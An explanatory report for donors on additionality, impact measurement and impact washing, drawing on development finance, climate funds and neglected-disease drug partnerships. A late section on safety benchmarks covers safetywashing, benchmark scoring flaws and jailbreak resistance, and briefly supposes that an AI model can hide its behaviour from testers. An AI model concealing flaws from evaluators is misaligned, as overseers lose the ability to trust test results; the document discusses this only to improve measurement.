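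The researchers divided each country's lending into nine sectors and tested whether commercial banks lent more in a sector after a development bank joined a loan there. They excluded the loans the development bank had joined. They also controlled for permanent differences between sectors in each country, and for any change that affected a whole country or a whole sector worldwide in a given year. Over three years, each dollar from a development bank was associated with about $7 of commercial lending. Loans also had more lenders and ran for about a year longer.

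The $7 estimate is uncertain. A second calculation, using lending per person, gave a similar figure only after the researchers dropped countries with few loans. There were also weak signs that lending was already growing before the development banks arrived, and some of the effects were smaller in low-income countries. Most importantly, the development banks in the study lent on commercial terms. If the $7 estimate is right, it shows the value of a knowledgeable and well-connected lender but is little evidence about the effect of subsidies.

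Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021), in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, showed how easily this type of research can go wrong. They built a simulated world in which they knew the right answer:

1. They created thousands of projects in 90 countries, each with an expected return.
2. Development banks chose some of the projects, and private investors then funded every remaining project whose return was high enough.
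3. The researchers applied standard statistical methods to the results, as if they didn't know how anyone had chosen.

In one version, the development banks picked only projects that private investors would have funded anyway, so their money added nothing to total investment. Yet estimates from the standard methods showed each dollar adding $3.00 to $3.50. Countries with many good projects attracted both kinds of investor, which made it look as if the development banks had drawn in the private investors. When the development banks funded only projects that private investors would have refused, each dollar added $1, but the same methods produced estimates showing a reduction in investment.

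Better measures of project quality reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Broccolini and colleagues' method is stricter than the ones in the simulation, but a boom in one country's oil industry could still look like the effect of a development bank. Their result did hold when they checked for steady trends of this kind.

Comparing individual companies doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, Carter and colleagues gave an imaginary researcher excellent data on every project. The researcher classed 73% of the development banks' projects as additional because private investors seldom funded projects like them. In fact none were, because private investors would have funded the projects if the development banks hadn't done so first. An AI safety fund could make the same mistake if it filled its companies' funding rounds itself, then treated their having few commercial investors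 as evidence that its money was additional.

Carter and colleagues recommend that investors estimate the probability that a deal is additional, such as 60–80%, instead of declaring it additional or not. This probability is the *p* in the break-even condition. Carter was working for the UK's development finance institution by the time the article appeared, and such institutions benefit if nobody can demand proof from them. But the simulations are just as damaging to the institutions' own claims. The article describes their official method for counting private money as "not so much exercises in assessing additionality, then, as in asserting it".

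Rand and colleagues reviewed 81 studies for Denmark's foreign ministry and found some successes but few convincing tests. One study found that African banks with support from development institutions expanded their lending less than similar banks without it. In Turkey, a programme that combined guarantees with training for banks increased lending to women without raising default rates. It seems to have worked because the banks had been too pessimistic about these customers.

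### A better test, from American energy start-ups

Grant competitions can provide stronger evidence, because they produce a ranked list of applicants. Companies just above and just below the cut-off are very similar, so a later difference between them probably comes from the grant. Sabrina Howell used this method in *Financing Innovation* (2017) to study small-business research awards from the US Department of Energy.

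A first award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The effect was larger for companies that were short of money. A second award of about $1 million did little to attract venture capital. Howell concluded that the money helped by letting companies build prototypes, so investors could see whether the technology worked, and that the government's approval probably wasn't what impressed them.

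Her results let us compare a leverage ratio with the true effect. Suppose every company that raises venture capital gets $5 million. The average winner then raises 19% × $5 million = $950,000, and the grant programme can report a ratio of 6.3 to one. But similar applicants that did not win raise $500,000 on average, so the grant caused only $450,000 of investment, or three dollars for each dollar granted. More than half of the reported investment would have happened anyway, even in a programme that worked very well.

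The awards were grants, so the government got no shares or repayment. A small sum, spent early on a specific unknown, still drew in commercial money. A donor who wants to attract investors to a safety technology doesn't necessarily have to invest in it.

### When the subsidy helps and when it is a gift

Rand and colleagues suggest first asking why commercial investors stay away. If a project would be profitable but lenders can't judge it or can't bear the risk, a guarantee or first-loss capital may help. If the project would earn too little even with cheap money, a guarantee won't solve the main problem. If investors would have accepted the deal without help, the subsidy is a gift to them. Where a subsidy is justified, it should be just large enough to change their decision, and it should end once they have the experience to judge such deals themselves.

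Large banks often take cheap credit from development institutions and lend it to customers they would have served anyway. Guarantees have a doubtful record too. According to Oil Change International, a 2024 World Bank working paper found little evidence that concessional guarantees brought in additional private money.

Azolla has a way to avoid giving money away. AgNavigator's *Too risky for VC?* reports that before each investment, the fund brings together potential later investors and asks whether the deal is too early or too risky for them now, and whether they would want it if the company reached certain milestones. Azolla invests only if the answer to both questions is yes, and then helps the company reach those milestones.

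Both questions are necessary. If investors would accept the deal now, the company doesn't need Azolla. If they wouldn't want it even after the milestones, Azolla's money won't bring in theirs. But investors can say yes without committing to anything. A donor could ask for something firmer, such as a signed commitment to invest $2 million if an independent laboratory confirms that the tool works.

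### Risk, ignorance or the lack of a buyer

An AI safety donor can use the same approach to decide whether first-loss capital would achieve anything.

| What keeps commercial investors away | Likely example | What first-loss capital would do | Probably a better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goodfire's latest round; most AI security software | Increase the profits of people who were investing anyway | A different company or a grant |
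| Losses they can't predict or bear | Insurance for AI agents | Absorb early claims while insurers learn | First-loss capital with an end date |
| Ignorance of whether the product works | New monitoring or hardware verification tools | Compensate investors if it fails, without showing whether it works | A small grant for a prototype or an independent trial |
| Lack of a buyer | Alignment research without a product | Share the losses of a company that earns nothing | A research grant, or payment for the work itself |

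A first-loss layer can waste donors' money where commercial money is plentiful. In Goodfire's $150 million round, a 20% layer would have cost donors $30 million up front to protect investors who put in their money without it.

Insurance is the most promising use, because an insurer has many policies and can usually survive some claims. Suppose an insurer collects $5 million a year in premiums for covering AI agents. It expects $4 million in claims, but thinks there is a 10% chance of $10 million. A donor could promise to pay the first $3 million of claims beyond the premiums. In a bad year, the insurer would then lose $2 million instead of $5 million. The promise would cost the donor an average of $300,000 a year (10% of $3 million). After several years, the insurer would have its own record of claims and could set prices without help.

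This arrangement has two dangers. Many businesses use the same few AI models, so one flaw could produce widespread, simultaneous claims that far exceed the donor's $3 million. Cheaper insurance could also encourage businesses to use agents they would otherwise have considered too risky. The donor should therefore pay only for policies that require customers to meet a demanding safety standard.

Howell's result suggests starting with a small grant when a company's technology is unproven. A hardware verification start-up might need $150,000 to test whether its method can locate a deliberately hidden chip. If the method works, investors have evidence they can use. If it fails, the donor has lost much less than a first-loss investor would have.

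A donor could also commit early to a safety fund that can't start until it reaches a minimum size. The donor should ask the managers how much other investors have promised and what would happen if the fund raised less. Committing $1 million on the condition that others put in $4 million guarantees a ratio of four to one, even if the others would have invested the $4 million anyway.

AI safety funders could eventually test their own influence as Howell tested the Department of Energy's. They would need to score every applicant, keep the scores of those they rejected, and check a few years later which companies had raised commercial money. One fund would have too few companies. Researchers would need about 200 on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20% in the share that raise money. Several funders would have to pool their scores and start keeping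 them in the same form now.

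## Measuring impact and inflated claims

Howell could measure what the Department of Energy's grants achieved because venture capital is easy to count and she could compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. Impact investors usually want to change something harder to count, such as poverty or emissions, and seldom have a comparison group. They rely instead on shared frameworks, most of which don't require an estimate of what would have happened without the investment.

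### What the frameworks record

IRIS+ is the GIIN's catalogue of standard measures, such as how many clients a company serves or how much energy its products save. Common definitions let an investor compare companies and add up their results.

The five dimensions of impact are questions about a company's effects. They came out of the Impact Management Project, a network of more than 2,000 organisations, according to GO Lab, a research centre at Oxford:

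- **What** outcome changes, and how much does it matter to the people affected?
- **Who** experiences it, and how badly served were they before?
- **How much** changes, for how many people and for how long?
- **Contribution:** is the result better than what would probably have happened anyway?
- **Risk:** how likely is the result to differ from what the investor expects?

Answering the contribution question requires estimating what would have happened without the company. Impact Frontiers, which publishes guidance for investors, suggests scenario analysis as an inexpensive way to do this, by considering what customers would probably have had if the company didn't exist. IRIS+ is little help with this. According to the GIIN's *IRIS+ and the Five Dimensions of Impact* (2019), very few of its measures fitted the contribution dimension. One that did was the greenhouse gas emissions of the product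 that a new one replaces.

The Operating Principles for Impact Management are nine rules for investors. Principle 3 requires them to document "a credible narrative" of their own contribution to each investment. According to guidance from Impact Principles (2025), they don't have to analyse additionality, which is hard to prove and might make investors pass up good opportunities. In nearly 170 disclosure statements, every investor described a contribution, but only 51% reported assessing it before investing, 33% monitoring it afterwards and 15% evaluating whether it had worked. Some investors are stricter. The Private Infrastructure Development Group, for example, which finances infrastructure in Africa and Asia, won't take part in a deal if its additionality is weak.

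| Framework | What it covers | Does it require a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ | Companies' activities and results | No, though a few measures compare a product with the one it replaces |
| Five dimensions | A company's effects on people and the environment | Yes in principle, though a market benchmark can stand in for a control group |
| Operating Principles | The investor's own procedures | No |

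### Acumen's 719 million lives

Acumen's *Annual Report 2024* counts 719 million "lives impacted" since 2001 by companies that Acumen and its funds have backed. Acumen's *Annual Report 2023* explains the method. Acumen counts a company's customers from the date Acumen invests until it exits. If a product serves a whole household, Acumen multiplies the count by the number of people who benefit. It then makes deductions for repeat customers, products that wear out and people reached by more than one company.

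The method doesn't subtract customers who would have bought something similar elsewhere, or sales the company would have made without Acumen. Consider a hypothetical company that sells a million solar lamps to households of five. If a fifth of the sales are to repeat customers, the company has reached 4 million people. If half of them would otherwise have bought a rival's lamp, it has made a difference to 2 million. If it would have sold 90% as many lamps without a particular investor, that investor has made a difference to 200,000. These figures still don't measure how much a lamp improves anyone's life.

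Acumen's total is uncertain even as a count of people. It includes 227 million lives for the first KawiSafi fund, and Acumen warns in a footnote that such figures could exceed a country's population because people replace old products and own several at once. Acumen deserves credit for publishing the warning. But in the same report, its chief executive presents a count of customers as something donors caused, telling supporters, "Because of your support, Acumen has impacted 719 million lives."

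Acumen and its funds had invested $312 million by then, or 43 cents for each life counted. That isn't comparable to a charity's cost of saving a life, because a life counted here can mean someone who got a solar lamp. The report's smaller figure for Acumen's Hardest-to-Reach programme is more informative. The programme has reached 300,000 people, 80% of whom got access to energy for the first time. Another supplier might have reached those first-time users later, but they weren't just switching from one supplier to another.

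### Tonnes a technology might avoid

Acumen also reports 94 million tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide emissions, based on its companies' own calculations. That figure describes products already sold. A climate venture fund often has to estimate what a technology could avoid once it is in wide use, as Breakthrough's half-gigaton rule requires. The basic calculation is

tonnes avoided = market size × market share × (baseline emissions − product's emissions) × investor's share of the credit

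where the baseline is what the replaced product would have emitted. A hypothetical low-carbon cement shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Its makers hope to win 25% of a market of 4 billion tonnes a year. Ordinary cement emits 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and theirs emits 0.2.

| Assumptions | Tonnes avoided a year |
|---|---|
| 25% market share, today's cement as the baseline, all the credit to one investor | 500 million |
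| Market share is 5% | 100 million |
| Ordinary cement would have improved to 0.4 anyway | 200 million |
| Investor takes 10% of the credit | 50 million |
| All three changes together | 4 million |

The first row meets Breakthrough's threshold exactly, and the figure in the last row is 125 times smaller. All the assumptions are defensible for a technology that won't be in wide use for fifteen years, and none of the rows accounts for the chance that the cement never works.

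The baseline is easy to get wrong because it changes over time. An electric bus avoids a lot of emissions if it replaces a diesel bus, but almost none if the city would otherwise have bought a different electric bus. An investor's share of the credit is even harder to estimate. An investor who supplied 10% of the money might claim 10% of the tonnes, which prevents double counting but doesn't measure additionality. Such an estimate can help a fund reject technologies whose best-case impact is small, but it shouldn't be reported as something the fund has achieved.

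### Asking the customers

A cheaper check is to ask customers whether a product helped them. 60 Decibels, a survey company that Acumen developed and spun out in 2019, does this mainly by phone, with more than 1,000 research assistants in 80 countries. The client supplies customers' phone numbers and approves the questions. 60 Decibels calls a random selection of those customers and compares their answers with those from its other surveys. Results take weeks, while a trial can take years.

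Such surveys can show things that sales figures don't, such as how poor the customers are or whether the product broke. In a survey of 214 farmers who supplied Lizard Earth, the cocoa company that repays Acumen from its revenue, 72% said their quality of life had very much improved. But the survey had no comparison group, so a good harvest or a rise in cocoa prices could have produced some of those answers. Farmers who had stopped supplying the company might also have answered differently.

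A trial by Root Capital, a nonprofit lender to farm businesses, shows how such answers can mislead. Its phone-based training had produced good results with coffee farmers in Rwanda, so in 2024 it tried the same service with macadamia farmers in Kenya. *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact* (Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen, 2026) reports that more of the surveyed farmers would recommend the service than would not. But a randomised trial found no significant improvement in farmers' knowledge of growing macadamias, which was the whole purpose of the service. Only 9% of the roughly 6,000 registered farmers answered the final survey, and only 6% remembered receiving the training materials. The lessons might have worked for farmers who used them, but the service as delivered didn't work, and Root Capital stopped the expansion.

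Phone interviews may add their own errors. In *Impact of Survey Mode on Measuring Water, Sanitation, and Hygiene (WaSH) Outcomes*, Al Rafi randomly assigned people in Ethiopia to a phone or face-to-face interview. The share who reported having improved sanitation was 27.5 percentage points higher in the phone group, perhaps because people give more flattering answers when the interviewer can't see their toilet. The problem seems smaller for less sensitive subjects. *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers* cites evidence that moving from in-person to phone interviews doesn't often change the average answers of very small businesses.

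### Impact washing and honest error

Impact washing means presenting an investment as more beneficial than the evidence supports. A wrong forecast is an honest error if it was reasonable and the investor explained the method and corrected the forecast when results disappointed. It becomes impact washing if the investor leaves out known weaknesses or keeps repeating the forecast after the evidence has changed. Root Capital made an honest error in believing that its training would work in Kenya, but it would have been impact washing to publish the farmers' recommendations and leave out the trial.

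Outsiders can rarely see what an investor knew, so nobody can say exactly how common impact washing is, but surveys suggest that investors seldom admit to disappointing results. In a 2013 survey of 99 organisations, only 2% reported impact below their expectations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Impact Investors Report Satisfaction—and Cite Challenges* (2013). In the GIIN's surveys in the following years, the figure stayed between 1% and 3%. These are shares of investors, though people sometimes quote them as shares of investments. An investor with several failures can still be satisfied overall. Even so, the figures look very low beside Acumen's judgement that three-eighths of its companies made little or no progress against poverty.

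In the GIIN's 2025 survey of 429 organisations, 88% had met or exceeded their impact goals, according to OnImpact. Some of the other 12% may not have known whether they had met theirs. Investors don't seem to trust each other's figures, since ImpactAlpha's *Survey of GPs, LPs and advisors shows impact investors to be hopeful* reports that inconsistent data and exaggerated impact claims are their top concern.

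Interviews at 135 impact investing organisations help explain the high success rates. For Impact Entrepreneur's *Impact Underperformance*, Brown and Lauren Kaufmann asked for examples of deals with good and disappointing impact. When describing a success, 82% of respondents used impact measures, but only 24% did so when describing a disappointment, talking instead about poor sales or bad management. Many seemed to assume that a carefully chosen company was doing good as long as it kept growing.

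Kaufmann found the same habit in another study, based on 124 interviews and an experiment. According to Raconteur, more than half of the investors thought that financial success and social impact were inseparable, and investors' attention to the risk of failing to have an impact often faded after they invested. This looks more like wishful thinking than deceit, but investors who never look for failures will still end up making inflated claims.

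Measuring impact well can also help companies earn and raise more money. *Measuring the Impact of Impact Measurement* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 163 young Indian companies that had social aims. All of them took a course on measuring impact. Half also got help choosing measures, along with surveys of their customers, staff and suppliers and a report of the results. Over about a year, these companies added about $20,000 more in annual revenue than the others and raised about $43,000 more in outside capital, roughly doubling the growth in both.

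The companies may have learned which customers valued them most, or the numbers may have impressed investors. A second experiment supports the latter. Researchers showed 223 investors made-up company profiles and offered to introduce them to real companies that matched their preferences. A high figure for how much more value customers got from the company than from their next-best alternative raised investors' interest about as much as profitability did. A general statement about the company's good work made no significant difference.

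This is encouraging for honest companies, especially since the measure investors liked includes a comparison with the alternative. But the experiment didn't test whether investors could spot an inflated number, and companies have a reason to inflate their numbers if good ones help them raise money.

### Outside verification and pay tied to impact

Investors who sign the Operating Principles must publish a statement every year and regularly have an independent party verify it. Impact Principles' *Common & Emerging Practices* presents this as a way to reduce impact washing. But the verifier only confirms that the investor's management system follows the principles, and an investor can have an excellent system for collecting data on companies that achieve very little. In the disclosure figures, two-thirds of the investors didn't report monitoring their own contribution, which shows how little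 this verification demands. BlueMark, a verification firm, treats checking an investor's procedures and checking its reported results as separate services. A donor who reads that a fund is "verified" should ask which of the two the verifier checked.

Funds can tie managers' pay directly to results, as Vox Capital did with a bonus for reaching poor workers through Sautil. We can't tell from one fund whether its managers would have behaved differently without the bonus, but the design is sensible because it countered a specific temptation to favour better-paid workers.

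A bonus based on a broader measure, such as lives reached, could do harm. The managers in the opening section's example earned $25 million from their fund's profits. If half of that depended on lives reached, they would have a $12.5 million incentive to raise that number, which they could do by backing cheap products for large households. A donor could base the bonus on an outside evaluation instead, but a good one may not be ready before the fund closes.

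### AI safety has no tonne of carbon

Climate investors disagree about baselines, but they all count tonnes of emissions. Dan Firger, who worked on the Climate Capital Reset interviews, argues in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* that AI has no such universally accepted measure. In March 2026, his advisory firm published *From Carbon to Code* with the Omidyar Network, a white paper based on dozens of interviews with people who built the main climate finance initiatives, including the standards for companies' climate disclosures.

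According to Firger, those initiatives did well when financial regulators sponsored them, they presented climate change as a business issue, and they gave markets years to adapt. They did badly when they drifted into wider social and political questions. Too many overlapping initiatives also confused investors. He wants investors to start now with "good enough" definitions and measures instead of waiting for a perfect standard.

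Investors in AI can already consult the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), Makinde and Lee's guide in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a due diligence tool for venture funds that three other organisations launched in late 2025. A coalition of investors has also been pressing technology companies to be more open about AI ethics. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports that 52 of 76 companies responded in some way, though the quality of their answers varied widely.

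Firger's advice is mainly for investors in ordinary companies that build or use AI. He tells them to concentrate on risks that could affect a company's finances. That focus makes sense for a pension fund but is too narrow for AI safety donors, because the harms that worry them most would fall largely on people who own no shares in the company. But his warning about overlap applies directly to these donors. A start-up with ten staff can't fill in a different questionnaire for each of five donors, so safety funders should agree on a few measures before each invents its own.

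### Safety scores that track capability

The obvious candidate for a common measure is a safety benchmark, a standard test that gives each AI model a score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, examined whether such scores measured safety or just how capable a model was. It combined the results of about a dozen general tests, on subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

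| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 95.5% |
| MT-Bench | Whether people would like its answers | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

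The Brier score and calibration error are supposed to measure the same thing but give very different results. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 100% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.05. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score therefore mostly rewards accuracy, and a developer could improve it by training a larger model and call that progress on safety. Ren and colleagues named this safetywashing and warned that researchers also have a reason to do it in grant applications.

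A high correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capabilities suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, with or without the donor's money. The problem may still be important, but a grant to work on it may not be additional. A low correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capabilities.

More recent work has found problems beyond capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models label records of what agents did as safe or unsafe, and about 53% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, because that measure gives no direct credit for recognising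 safe behaviour.

The benchmarks also ranked models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but came last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that isn't capable enough to finish can look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues don't consider the different rankings a flaw, since the benchmarks test different things, but they mean that no single score can measure an agent's overall safety. However, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, even after allowing for general knowledge.

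A donor can still use a benchmark to compare the same model with and without the company's tool, which keeps capability roughly constant. Donors should also ask how a program that always gives the same answer would score.

### What a funder could observe instead

A benchmark can't show whether anybody uses a safety company's work. To find that out, a funder has to look at what AI developers do, and companies can manipulate measures of that too.

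| What the funder observes | How a company could game it | A version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Developers adopt the tool | Give away trials and call each one a customer | Count only developers that use it on released models and renew |
| Developers fix the flaws it finds | Report one flaw as twenty, or report trivial ones | Have outsiders group and grade the flaws, then retest with new examples |
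| Testers find flaws planted on purpose | Label everything dangerous | Include clean models and count false alarms |
| A developer delays or changes a release | Take credit for a delay with other causes | Ask the developer to record its plans before the test |
| Outside researchers use its published methods | Arrange citations from friends | Count only independent replications |

Developers hold most of this information, so a donor should ask a company to negotiate the right to share it, without technical details if necessary, before signing contracts with them. Donors should also be careful about tying payment to any single measure. A bonus for every flaw found would encourage a company to search for many easy flaws instead of a few dangerous ones.

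Even honest figures don't show what the company added, because the developer might have found the same flaws itself. The developer's own team and the outside company could check this by testing the same model separately before they compare results. If the developer's team finds 30 serious flaws and the company finds 40, and 25 of these were found by both, the company has added 15. The developer might have found some of those 15 later, in which case the company's contribution was to find them sooner. Testing everything twice is expensive, so a funder could save this for big decisions, such as whether to put several million dollars into the company. Root Capital gives similar advice about randomised trials.

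Planted flaws can also help show whether a fall in the number of flaws found means that models have become safer or that testers are missing more of them. Suppose a company finds 50 real flaws in a developer's models one year and 20 the next, along with 80% of the planted flaws in the first year and 30% in the second. Dividing by those rates gives an estimate of about 63 real flaws in the first year (50 / 0.8) and 67 in the second (20 / 0.3), so the models probably haven't become safer. The estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If the real ones are harder to find, as they may well be in a model that can hide its behaviour, both totals are too low.

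## Product development partnerships: the nonprofit alternative

Impact investors need a company that can sell something. Some diseases mainly affect people too poor for sales to cover the cost of research, so there is often no company to invest in. Product development partnerships (PDPs) are nonprofits that try to fill this gap. They use grants from governments and foundations to run portfolios of drug, vaccine or diagnostic projects with companies and universities.

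### A disease without paying customers

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s, doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. Anderson (2026) reports in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* that the maker of a safer treatment had stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable.

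Companies usually recover research costs by selling a drug under a patent, which keeps competitors out. But a patent is worth little if patients can pay very little. If a drug costs €60 million to develop and 10,000 patients a year can each pay €10, sales would take 600 years to cover the research.

About a dozen PDPs started around the turn of the century. Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) and the TB Alliance each work on one disease. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which Médecins Sans Frontières and several research institutes founded in 2003, works on many. In 2018, DNDi and its partners delivered fexinidazole, the first simple and safe oral treatment for the most common form of sleeping sickness, according to African Arguments' *A drug development model for the diseases the world forgot*. In June 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole,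 a single-dose successor that DNDi developed with the drug company Sanofi.

### From a target to a medicine

PDPs differ in the details, but a DNDi project typically goes through six steps:

1. **Set the target.** DNDi writes a target product profile, a list of what the medicine must do. For sleeping sickness, it might ask for tablets that work at every stage of the disease and that a village clinic can store and hand out.
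2. **Find compounds.** DNDi has no laboratories or clinics of its own, so it looks for compounds in companies and universities. Van Beek and Alesandrini (2010) describe a portfolio that mixes entirely new compounds with quicker improvements to existing drugs.
3. **Contract the work.** One partner may refine the compound while others manufacture it or run the trials. DNDi pays many of its suppliers only when they reach agreed milestones.
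4. **Continue or stop.** Before each more expensive stage, DNDi compares the results with the target, with advice from outside scientists. It can drop a compound that is toxic or too weak, however well the team has worked.
5. **License the product.** A drug company registers and manufactures the medicine, under a contract that covers price and supply.
6. **Get it used.** DNDi helps health ministries train staff, change treatment guidelines and plan orders.

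Because a PDP has several projects aimed at the same need, it can stop one and continue the others. In 2024, DNDi funded work on three compounds against parasitic worms. DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) shows that in 2025 DNDi spent nothing on one of them, 46% less on another and 27% more on the third. Scientific results may not have been the only reason for these changes, since the Gates Foundation had cut a grant for this area from $8.2 million to $2.0 million.

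### Products and failures

DNDi spent about €182.5 million in its first ten years and delivered six treatments, or one for every €30 million (DNDi, 2013). All six used existing drugs in new combinations, doses or places. The money also paid for work on 12 entirely new compounds still in development, so the average is a poor guide to what either kind of project costs.

Fexinidazole came from a compound that the German company Hoechst had abandoned in the 1980s. It worked against sleeping sickness but failed against visceral leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease, because patients in a Sudanese trial relapsed. DNDi stopped that project and kept looking for other leishmaniasis drugs.

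The TB Alliance had an expensive failure before its best-known success. In 2014, a trial with nearly 2,000 patients showed that patients relapsed more often after either of two four-month tuberculosis treatments than after the standard six-month one. In 2019, US regulators approved the TB Alliance's drug pretomanid, for use with two other drugs against highly resistant tuberculosis. About 90% of the 109 patients in the main trial did well on a six-month course of tablets. Older treatments often lasted 18 months or more and failed at a much higher rate. The TB Alliance licensed pretomanid to several generic drug makers so they would compete on price.

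MMV often works with large drug companies that already sell malaria medicines. In July 2025, Swiss regulators approved the first malaria treatment designed for newborns and very small babies, which MMV developed with Novartis. The treatment adapts an existing drug, so developing it was much less risky than developing a new compound. In September 2026, GHTC's *Research Roundup* (2026) covered the rollout of a newborn antimalarial, which health workers had begun using.

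### What a new drug costs

DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* puts the direct cost of a project at between about €4 million and €60 million, based on seven registered treatments and one in late development. Those figures leave out failed projects, even though only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If each drug's trial costs €10 million and half the drugs fail, each success costs €20 million. Adjusting for failures this way at every stage, DNDi estimates €4–32 million for a treatment based on existing drugs and €60–190 million for an entirely new one.

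The usual industry estimate for a new drug is $2.6 billion. Health Policy Watch's *Non-Profit R&D Can Successfully Bring New Treatments For Neglected Diseases To Market* explains why this figure isn't directly comparable with DNDi's costs. DNDi works on a few infectious diseases, and the industry figure includes opportunity cost, meaning what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. The PDPs' own *Keeping the Promise 2023 Update* makes a fairer comparison, using an industry figure of €1.2 billion that leaves out opportunity cost.

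DNDi's figures also leave out the compounds, staff time and services that companies donate, which on average are worth 12.5% of its spending. The table adds these items back. The last row doubles the costs, since including opportunity cost roughly doubles the industry estimate.

| What the estimate includes | DNDi, new drug | Drug industry, new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent, including on failures | €60–190m | about €1.2bn |
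| The same, plus donated work at the average rate | €68–214m | about €1.2bn |
| The same, plus opportunity cost | about €135–430m | about €2.3bn |

The average rate may be too low for recent projects. In 2025, partners declared donations worth €16.0 million, equal to 30% of DNDi's own spending. Visceral leishmaniasis projects received €14.0 million of this, nearly twice what DNDi itself spent on all forms of leishmaniasis. DNDi records only what its partners agree to declare and auditors can check. It also cannot count what a company spent discovering a compound years before donating it.

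Even with these corrections, DNDi's most expensive drugs cost about a fifth of the industry average to develop. That doesn't prove that nonprofits are more efficient, because the industry average includes cancer and dementia drugs, which need longer trials and fail more often, while doctors can often tell within months whether an infection has gone. Endpoints News' *A radically inexpensive, non-profit approach can transform drug R&D* was sceptical when *Nature* compared DNDi's whole $290 million budget, which had by then produced six treatments, with the cost of a single industry drug. The six were cheap to develop mainly because others had already invented the ingredients. Nobody has run a fair test, which would give a nonprofit and a company the same disease, starting compound and donated help.

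### PDPs and venture-funded companies

A young drug company often depends on one compound and may close if it fails, so its managers have a strong reason to continue after a bad result. A PDP can stop a failing project and keep its staff. But PDP managers spend other people's money and don't owe anyone a profit. Venture investors commonly pay in instalments and stop when a company misses its targets, which can be stricter than oversight by a committee of scientific advisers.

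Companies are better than PDPs at raising large sums for late trials, as long as the drug has rich customers. PDPs have to ask donors for more money. According to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026), many drugs for neglected diseases are entering expensive clinical trials just as donor funding falls.

Donors to a PDP also give up any chance of getting their money back, although the PDP itself occasionally earns some. When US regulators approve a drug for certain neglected diseases, they can award a priority review voucher. Its owner can use it to get a faster review for another drug, or sell it. DNDi's share of the voucher for fexinidazole was worth €39 million, slightly more than DNDi spent on research in 2025. This income depends on a US law and comes only after a drug is approved.

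### Falling funding and a few large donors

The annual G-FINDER survey tracks research funding for neglected diseases. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that the total was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. PATH reports that it fell by nearly $97 million more in 2024, the third annual fall in a row.

PDPs have fared worse than the field as a whole. Anderson reports that their funding for this research fell for five consecutive years, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, then cut its PDP grants by nearly a quarter in 2024. Britain raised its contribution by 55% that year, from $40 million, but is reducing its aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027. In May 2026, it announced awards to ten organisations for 2025–2028, after a 2024 competition (FCDO, 2026).

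DNDi illustrates how a PDP cuts back when donors give less. Its income from governments and international bodies fell from €40.6 million in 2024 to €31.0 million in 2025, and it cut research and access spending by 23%, with some areas cut much more than others.

| Stage of DNDi's projects | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | €9.5m | €8.0m | −15% |
| Laboratory safety work and early trials | €11.1m | €10.5m | −5% |
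| Large trials and registration | €9.4m | €7.1m | −24% |
| Getting products used | €9.6m | €3.4m | −65% |

Some projects may have ended, and up to €1.9 million of the fall in the last row may come from a change in how DNDi classified its leishmaniasis work. Even with that money added back, spending on getting products used fell by about 45%. DNDi also doubled its executive team to ten people in 2025, mainly to add regional directors and new senior roles, and the cost of executive management rose by 48%. Donors could reasonably ask whether that was the right year to expand the team.

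A nonprofit has to work on something donors care about, even though it doesn't need customers. Britain, the Gates Foundation and Médecins Sans Frontières account for nearly half of the contributions that DNDi has received or been promised since 2003. The Gates Foundation alone supplied 83% of philanthropic funding for neglected-disease research in 2023, according to *Smart Decisions*. About 66% of that year's $4.17 billion in neglected-disease research funding went to high-profile diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, according to Devex's *Can innovative models close financing gaps for neglected disease R&D*. Leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that kills nearly 60,000 people a year, got 0.1%, or about $4 million.

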